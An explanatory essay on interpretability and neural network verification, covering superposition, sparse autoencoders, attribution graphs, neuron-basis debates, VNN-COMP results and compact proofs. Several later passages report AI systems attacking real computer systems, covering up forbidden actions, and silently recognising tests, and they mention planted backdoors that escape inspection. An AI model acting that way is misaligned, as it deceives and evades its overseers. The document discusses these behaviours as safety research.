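The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the theory that a network with more features than units stores them as overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has only two numbers to record whether a text is in French, mentions a law or mentions a colour. It can give the three features directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When a text has several of these features, the layer stores the sum of their vectors. A later layer scores each feature by multiplying each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results.

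| Text | Stored numbers | French score | Law score | Colour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Law only | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| French and law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, so the later layer can perfectly recover any feature that is active alone. When two features are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Neither stored number represents a single feature. The first, for example, is 1 for French and −0.5 for both law and colour.

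This trade-off is worthwhile when features are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in only about 0.03%. A layer that reserved one number for French and the other for law could not represent the colour, which appears in 1% of texts. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks to compress features and restore them. The networks represented more features than they had dimensions when the features were rare, but not when they were common.

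Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons, and superposition is a theory about what causes them. A neuron could also seem to respond to unrelated inputs because the people studying it have missed what those inputs have in common.

### Learning a new set of variables

If features overlap like this, the useful variables are directions that nobody knows in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to find them. It converts a vector x of activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

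```
features = relu(E @ x + b)
copy = D @ features + c
```

Here E and D are tables of weights, b and c are biases, and @ multiplies a table by a vector. Training lowers

|x − copy|² + s × (sum of the features),

which favours accurate copies that use few features. The number s sets the balance between the two. In the example above, E and D could both hold the three directions, with no biases. For a text that is only French, the features would be (1, 0, 0) and the copy would be exact. For a French text about a law, they would be (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the copy would be only half as long as the original vector.

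Anthropic trained autoencoders on a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. A person then rated each neuron, and each feature the autoencoders found, from 0 to 14 for how clear and consistent its meaning was. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12.

The main weakness of autoencoders is that they copy a model's internal activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer of a language model usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thinks many people missed this because most papers reported the increase in loss on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5, because improvements require far more training when the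 loss is already low. Common summary scores can also be high for autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, so a high score doesn't establish that training the network produced the features.

An autoencoder divides the memory into variables but leaves the instructions in the old coordinates. A *transcoder* also covers the operation, by reading the input to an MLP and predicting the MLP's output through a sparse list of features. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) did the same for attention in GPT-2, with separate transcoders for the comparisons between tokens and for the information that the heads copy. Only about 10 to 20 features per token were active in the comparison transcoders, which is few enough to read. But a transcoder learns only to imitate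 an output, and it may compute that output differently from the original network.

### Tracing a single prompt

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic drew *attribution graphs*, which map how a model gets from a prompt to its next token. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, ran the prompt, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. Then they discarded the weakest contributions.

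Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin", and the graph has features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the model had computed an intermediate value and used it, much as a program would.

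The graphs leave a lot unexplained. Each contains *error nodes*, which hold the part of an MLP's output that the transcoders failed to reproduce. When the researchers ran an 18-layer research model on transcoders without these corrections, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of a varied set of prompts. The method also takes the attention proportions from the original run as given, so a graph can show what information moved between two tokens but not why an attention head linked them. In the Haiku study, the researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

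Even a complete graph would cover only one prompt, so it would be closer to an execution trace than to source code. To predict what the model does with another prompt, a researcher has to draw another graph or find a pattern that many graphs share.

### Splitting the weights, or removing most of them

*Parameter decomposition* starts from the weights instead of the activations. It splits the network's weights into simple components that add up to the originals, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. For example, the maximum network's nine weights split into three components, each containing the weights into and out of one unit. On (3, 5) only the component for h2 matters, and on (−4, −1) only the one for h3. Because the components must add up to the real weights, this method is less likely to produce an imitation that works differently from the network.

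In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey train a rule to predict which components a network needs to process an input. They check the rule by shrinking the other components by random amounts and seeing whether the output changes. On a toy network that packs five features into two dimensions, the method recovered five components, one for each feature. But the researchers could tell when a decomposition was right because they already knew how their toy networks worked, and no one has that knowledge of a large language model.

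In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make networks readable by keeping nearly all the weights at zero during training, so that each unit connected to only a few others. They then removed every part that a given task didn't need. At the same loss on the task, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks. One task was to close a string in Python with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the string.

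Most programmers would recognise that method. However, these networks need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones with similar abilities. The researchers also had not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### The return to neurons

Much of this work is based on the belief that individual neurons make poor variables, but several groups questioned that belief in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and introduced a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons.

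A broader challenge came in October from Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to make the case for superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the original evidence. Cammarata and Olah had found the circuit that introduced the idea in 2019. In it, a car feature seemed to be stored across unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Cammarata also thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

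Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret. With architectural changes that help deep layers learn, and with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where larger versions had several. If a shortage of space caused superposition, the smallest versions should instead have mixed unrelated things the most.

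On this account, most neurons that seem to have unrelated functions developed through what Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its functions were unrelated.

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs separately, as *poles*. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

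The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict judge could count separately. Cammarata says the number is only a broad indication. An inventive person can also find something in common between almost any two things, so there is a risk of explaining too much. A better test of a description is whether it predicts what the neuron will do.

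In Goodfire's companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied and gave it to a judge model, which could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description like "mentions of Colorado" could pass even if the neuron also responds to Utah. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

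*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of a Gospel, and in each case it adds the word "John". The neuron is like a subroutine that two unrelated parts of a program call for the same result.

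In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When the researchers moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of them, so a reader wouldn't need a new set of labels for each layer. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. But a reader who knows that a neuron adds "John" also needs to know all the circumstances in which it does so, and the automatic description of when this neuron activates did not mention John.

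The neurons already have some practical use. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### From readable variables to a readable program

*Media Monitor* reports three researchers' reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. The experiments published in November partly address Potts's objection, but Hilton's still stands because a list of variables does not yet explain the program. Cammarata acknowledges that the work isn't a full solution and that nobody knows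 how much combinations of neurons matter.

The number of variables is also a problem. Tigges and colleagues tested a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. They kept only the strongest 7.8% of the chosen experts' activations for each token and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. In a reply on LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked how many neurons other models need if their loss may rise by the same 2.9%. These are the results for four families of ordinary, or dense, models:

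| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to preserve their predictions. In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number in use still rises. At one second per neuron, reading what the largest Gemma 3 model does for a single token would take more than three days. This counts against the idea that clear neurons would make a whole model readable. It doesn't rule out small circuits, because explaining one behaviour should take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions.

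The reply also questions part of the evidence for clean neurons. Neurons inside experts look unusually selective, but the router has already sorted the tokens they receive. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It is still unknown whether this applies to the model Goodfire tested.

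### Poor tools or no short program?

Researchers disagree about why large models are so hard to read. Furman, who proposed that training searches for simple programs, blames the tools and cites an experiment by two neuroscientists. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors that ran early video games, and studied it with methods neuroscientists use on brains. For example, they disabled one transistor at a time to see which of three games would still start. Some transistors mattered for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but it would be wrong to call them Donkey Kong transistors, because each performs a tiny step of arithmetic or control that isn't specific to any game. The methods found many patterns but didn't reveal how the chip processes information, which engineers understand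 completely.

The chip was running a program, so the absence of a program can't explain the failure. But the study doesn't show that networks contain readable programs, because the chip, unlike a network's weights, was designed by people out of registers and adders. As with the networks that learned modular multiplication, blaming the tools for a failure to find a program is convincing only once better tools find one.

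Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that people will be able to read a large language model as code. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that it may be intractable to compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that years of effort have produced little of practical value. They would rather study a model's high-level representations, as scientists do with other complex systems.

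At 40 characters a line, a terabyte would be 25 billion lines of code. Olah never expected a short explanation, and points out that people have often managed to understand compiled operating systems, which are also very large. Much of a language model's terabyte probably stores facts, and the procedure for looking them up could be short even if the list is enormous, just as a person can understand how to use a telephone directory without memorising it. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is stronger where the procedure itself consists of many separate rules, as it seems to in language models' arithmetic.

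AI agents could also do the reading. Goodfire used them to describe neurons, and they could work through far more of a model than any team of people. But people would then have to trust the agents' account or find a way to check it.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, questions whether the alternatives to neural networks are any better. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), Wentworth argues that symbolic systems built by hand look readable largely because their builders gave the symbols English names. Take a rule from a medical program:

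```
if fever and stiff_neck: suspect(meningitis)
```

The computer would run `if x17 and x4: suspect(x92)` the same way, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it. Even the name `fever` doesn't guarantee that the variable tracks fever. It might record only whether the patient mentioned feeling hot.

A variable's name does, however, record what somebody meant the variable to do. A reviewer can ask where the value of `fever` comes from, compare it with thermometer readings, and report a fault if the two don't match. Boge and Grünke found that simulations differ from machine learning in this way, since someone once knew why each line of the simulation was there. Wentworth is right that switching to symbols would not make a system readable, and a hand-built system with millions of undocumented rules could be as opaque as a network. But the record of intentions is valuable, and researchers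 who label neurons have to create one for a system that never had it.

### Safety tools without a full explanation

Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved on without settling this dispute. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure its progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads the team, described a study of models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Nanda said that attempting near-complete understanding had been useless for this work, but that subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another had helped.

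Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced in December 2026. Over the previous year, the team had moved from aiming mainly at a full understanding of how models work to concentrating on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, and the need for tools had become more pressing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

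*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates activations into English. The method starts with two copies of a language model. One copy turns a vector of activations into a written description, and the other rebuilds the vector from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the rebuilt vector accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested but did not say so.

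A tool of this kind is more like a debugger that summarises a program's memory than like source code. Its summaries can reveal things that a monitor of the model's text would miss, but training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of model can deliberately plant harmful behaviour that no feasible inspection would detect.

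## What can be proved about a learned program?

Researchers can test an interpretation of a network on only some inputs, but a proof would cover every input in a stated range. *Formal verification*, the search for such proofs, needs an exact description of the program and a specification to check it against. A trained network's weights provide the description, but a specification is much harder to get.

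### Bounding a network's output

In one respect, it is easier to prove things about networks than about most software. No procedure can decide for every ordinary program whether it will finish, because a loop may run for an unknown number of steps. A standard network has no loops, so it always finishes after a number of steps known in advance. If it uses ReLU, it is also *piecewise linear*, meaning that its output is a linear function of its input for each on-off pattern of its units. A computer could in principle prove a limit on the output by checking each pattern's region of inputs.

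There are usually far too many regions for this, so verification programs, or *verifiers*, start with a rough calculation that covers many regions at once. The simplest is *interval bound propagation*, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Here it is for the maximum network, with a and b anywhere between 0 and 1:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
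| h1 = ReLU(a − b) | 0 | 1 |
| h2 = ReLU(b) | 0 | 1 |
| h3 = ReLU(−b) | 0 | 0 |
| out = h1 + h2 − h3 | 0 | 2 |

The larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1, so the interval bound is correct but twice as wide as the true range. It proves that the output never exceeds 2, but not that it never exceeds 1. The output could reach 2 only if b were 0 in the first row and 1 in the second, and the calculation allows this because it doesn't track that both rows use the same b.

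Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bound. Treating b from 0 to 0.5 separately from b from 0.5 to 1 lowers the upper bound on the output to 1.5. Ten slices lower it to 1.1, and n slices to 1 + 1/n, which never reaches 1. Splitting on whether a unit is on or off works better, provided we keep the formulas instead of replacing them with intervals. If a is at least b, then h1 is a − b and the output is (a − b) + b = a. If a is smaller, h1 is zero and the output is b. Both are between 0 and 1, which completes the proof. Three units could have needed eight cases, but this proof needs only two, because the intervals already show that h2 always equals b and h3 is always zero.

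Verifiers can also improve the bound before splitting. When a − b lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(a − b) is at most (a − b + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most (a − b + 1)/2 + b = (a + b + 1)/2, which can't exceed 1.5. This method, called *linear bound propagation*, gives a tighter bound than the interval method because it accounts for b appearing twice. The best verifiers combine it with splitting. They compute a bound, split on a unit whose state is uncertain, and repeat until they have proved every case or found a counterexample.

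### How hard the worst case is

Splitting can be very slow because a network with n ReLU units can require up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but any method that could always determine quickly whether one exists could also be used to solve many other hard problems quickly.

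One of those problems is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A small network can encode it, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such unit per clause, the units add up to zero exactly when every clause is true. Two more units per variable can rule out fractions. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1, so the sum of these differences across variables is zero only when no variable is a fraction. A verifier that could quickly determine whether both sums can be zero together could therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

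NP-completeness doesn't determine how slow the worst case must be. To estimate that, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that satisfiability takes exponential time even when each clause has only three variables. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) used it in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* to argue that no method can do much better than going through a ReLU network's regions one by one. Molter (2026) recounts in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* that OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm in October 2026 that refutes the hypothesis.

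The NP-completeness result still holds because it never depended on the hypothesis, but the claim that checking regions one by one is close to optimal has lost the hypothesis's support. Froese and colleagues also proved a weaker limit that still holds under a different standard conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. It rules out any algorithm that verifies these networks in time F(d) × Nᶜ, where d is the number of inputs, N is the size of the network's description and c is a constant. Having few inputs therefore helps less than one might hope. Molter describes a newer hypothesis about finding fully connected groups in graphs. It would probably restore the claim that region-by-region checking is close to optimal, since Froese and colleagues based their proof on a problem of that kind.

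None of this makes verifiers faster in practice. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) calculates how large a formula must be before the running time guaranteed by OpenAI's proof is shorter than the time needed to try every assignment. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the variables and clauses together must number more than 2 to the power of a billion.

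### What verifiers can handle

Proving a property of a particular network can be much easier than the worst case suggests. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, but the method could ignore or discard many of the units during its search. They proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course.

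Some of those early proofs took days. In 2026 the same networks were a routine part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later there were 13 verifiers and 24 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of the 2026 problems:

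| Network's task | Weights | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | Similar sentences get the same label |
| Warn of aircraft collisions | 13,000 | The advice is right for stated ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Predict how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | The prediction stays in range, or moves in the right direction |
| Classify images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
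| Classify images into 100 types | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small pixel changes |
| Classify images with VGGNet16 | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Participants proposed many of the problems and chose which ones to include, so the result doesn't show that verifiers can settle 94% of the questions an engineer might ask. The largest network was also tested on some of the narrowest properties, such as those covering changes to a single pixel. The transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

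Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but this usually makes it less accurate. One competition network classifies 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of photographs, a verifier can also prove that no change of up to 2/255 in the pixel values would make the label wrong. A wider version is more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proportion with a proof falls to 60.3%, and 14% of proof attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classifies 57.2% of photographs correctly, and the proportion with a proof is 35.5%.

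How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the weights compute the function. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more units whose state is uncertain. A property that held before still holds but is harder to prove. Two learned programs for the same function can therefore differ in how easy they are to verify, as well as in how easy they are to read.

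### Checking the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and may have bugs. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. Verifiers earn 10 points for a right answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The organisers also include problems whose answers they know, such as networks that encode logical formulas, and others with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss.

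Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, with Anthropic's Claude Code doing most of the work. It settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error. This suggests that a shortage of programmers won't hold verification back for long, but independent checks become more important because people may not have read the verifier's code closely.

Checking a counterexample is easy, because anyone can run the network on it. To make proofs checkable too, some verifiers produce a *certificate*, a record of the argument that a much simpler program can go through step by step. Engineers then have to trust only the simpler program. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes such a checker for the verifier Marabou. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates, though its organisers want to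 in the long term.

### Properties nobody can write down

A verifier can prove only what somebody has stated precisely. *Robustness* is the most common property because it is easy to state. Around a particular input x₀, it requires that

if |x − x₀| ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ,

where ε is the largest permitted change to the input and δ the largest permitted change to the output. For a classifier, the requirement is usually that the label stays the same. The formula covers infinitely many inputs that are not in the dataset, which makes it much stronger than a low average loss, but all of them are close to x₀. A proof that the truck's detector recognises one photographed person despite a little noise in the pixels gives no guarantee about a different person, or the same person crouching.

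The aircraft networks allow broader properties because each of their five inputs has a plain meaning. An engineer can write "the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching" as ranges of angle and speed, but cannot write "an image that contains a person" as ranges of pixel values. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that specifications should cover the inputs a network will receive in practice, but usually nobody has a mathematical definition of those inputs. The common substitute is a small region around each training example.

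"Does not deceive" is much further from being provable. A definition would have to refer to what the model represents as true, what a reader will come to believe, and what is true. A true sentence can mislead, so checking the text alone would not be enough. A specification could in principle refer to the model's activations, but someone would first have to establish which of them represent what the model takes to be true, and the methods for finding them are still unreliable.

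In safeNLP, the closest problem in the competition, the formula to be proved leaves out much of the aim. Part of the problem concerns whether a chatbot will admit to being a machine. The network to verify is a classifier that recognises when a user is asking about this, so even a perfect proof wouldn't show that the chatbot answers honestly. A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector, which is reduced to 30 numbers before it reaches the classifier. The benchmark creates variants of each question by changing letters and words and by having another model rephrase it, then takes the smallest box that contains all the resulting vectors. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. But a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and most points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

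### From the network to the whole system

Even a perfect proof about a network covers only one part of a larger program. Other code scales the sensor readings before the network receives them and acts on the network's output. Cordeiro and colleagues divide a proof about the whole system into three steps. The first shows that the network's numerical inputs and outputs satisfy some property. The second shows that this property gives the right behaviour when other code converts between those numbers and real quantities. The third shows that the rest of the program is safe if the network behaves that way.

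The second step often causes problems. Suppose one input is 1 if the truck is carrying a load and 0 if it isn't. Checking the two values separately makes the verifier's work harder, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of such inputs. So engineers usually let the input take any value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a failure at 0.4, a value that can never occur. A specification language called Vehicle lets engineers write the property in terms of real-world quantities, and passes the result to a proof assistant that can reason about the rest of the system. In 2026, VNN-COMP introduced a more expressive specification format that can express properties relating several networks or several runs of one network.

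Another approach is to include the controller's surroundings in the network being verified. In one set of competition problems, the network combines a controller, a safety rule and the physics of the controlled system, so one proof covers all three for every state in a bounded range. These systems have only two to six state variables. In a related problem about a small drone, another trained network approximates the physics, so the proof applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

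A proof about a network can also fail to hold when the network runs, because verifiers often reason about exact real numbers while computers round. Simple algebra proves the maximum network correct, but with standard 32-bit numbers it returns 0 instead of 1 for the inputs 1 and −1,000,000,000. The first unit should hold 1,000,000,001, but the computer rounds this to 1,000,000,000, and the last line then subtracts the same amount. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who used rounding errors to find real counterexamples to supposedly proven networks, and others who built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier misses if it ignores rounding. Rounding also depends on the order of additions, which can change with the hardware.

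### Proofs that use an explanation

Most verifiers use a network's weights without an explanation of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first working out the algorithm the network had learned. They also aimed to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than robustness around a few.

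"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, trained to find the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, such lists. The networks all learned much the same method. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller whole number, so the largest number in the list dominates the head's output, and the output weights then copy it.

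A proof here consists of a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights, together with a mathematical argument that the program never overstates it. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. They devised 102 such proofs, including these:

| Method | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Operations |
|---|---|---|
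| Run the network on every list | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion |
| Check only lists with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵, about 34 million |
| Also treat parts of the network separately | 70.2% | 2²¹, about 2 million |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 34.9% | 2²¹, about 2 million |

The networks are equally good in every row, and only the guarantee changes. Running the networks on every possible list gives their exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how they work, and a language model has far too many possible inputs for this method.

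The second method uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. In the list (12, 40, 7, 23), the largest number is 40, and the network gives its answer at the last position, which holds 23. Simpler versions of this list keep 40 as the largest number and 23 in last place, and fill the rest using only one other number from the list, as in (12, 40, 12, 23) or (7, 40, 7, 23). If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. The program checks the simpler lists and counts as wrong any list on which it can't prove the network right. This lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points and cuts the work by a factor of about four million.

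The shorter proofs calculate the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which reduces computation by a further factor of 16. As in the interval bound, which let b be 0 in one place and 1 in another, these worst cases may be incompatible. Suppose one part contributes y to the right answer's score and another contributes 10 − y, with y between 0 and 10. The total is always 10, but the two separate minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues corrected for this by moving whatever depends mainly on the shared variable into one of the two parts before taking the minimums. The correction doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation, as the last two rows show.

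### Why small errors add up

These proofs become weak wherever the explanation is incomplete. A researcher may describe a table of weights as one simple pattern plus small leftovers that look like noise. In an experiment, the leftovers hardly matter because they mostly cancel out, but a proof has to cover the worst case for anything left unexplained. If 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1. Unless the researcher can show that the errors don't all have the same sign, the proof must allow for a sum of 1.

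The problem gets worse when one part feeds into another. The head compares numbers using the product of several tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues approximated this product directly, the error was small. When they approximated each table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why the noise in a network cancels out. If they are right, even an excellent account of what a large network does might not lead to a short proof.

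*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how the limit on total error can grow with depth. If a layer can magnify existing error by a factor K and adds new error e, the new limit is K times the previous one, plus e. With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the limit is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty. Real errors may be far smaller, but the proof can't rule out errors that large.

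That paper addresses another obstacle, which is that Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one task. It starts from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to rebuild the activations of many layers. In principle, a single recipe could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model, but when applied to a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful limit only for individual MLP layers, not for the whole model. Much of the error came from features that act on the same neuron at once, and training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps helped. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of what the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without that training, but the errors were still too large for a useful proof about the whole model.

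Compact proofs may be more useful for now as a test of explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider the method promising because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. They cite the dispute over networks that combine permutations, for which two teams had proposed incompatible algorithms. Wilson Wu and colleagues later found that a more detailed explanation of such networks gave a tighter guarantee at the same proof length. Comparing guarantees is a better way to choose between explanations than judging which sounds more convincing, because leaving out anything important weakens the guarantee.

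Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to give up worst-case proofs and accept estimates based on the assumption that noise will cancel unless there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC, which funded their work, has since used this approach in its methods for estimating a network's average output. Such an estimate could be very useful, but it can be wrong in a way that a proof can't, especially if someone has arranged the weights so that the errors add up instead of cancelling.

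### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for using proofs in AI safety is Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2024. It has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

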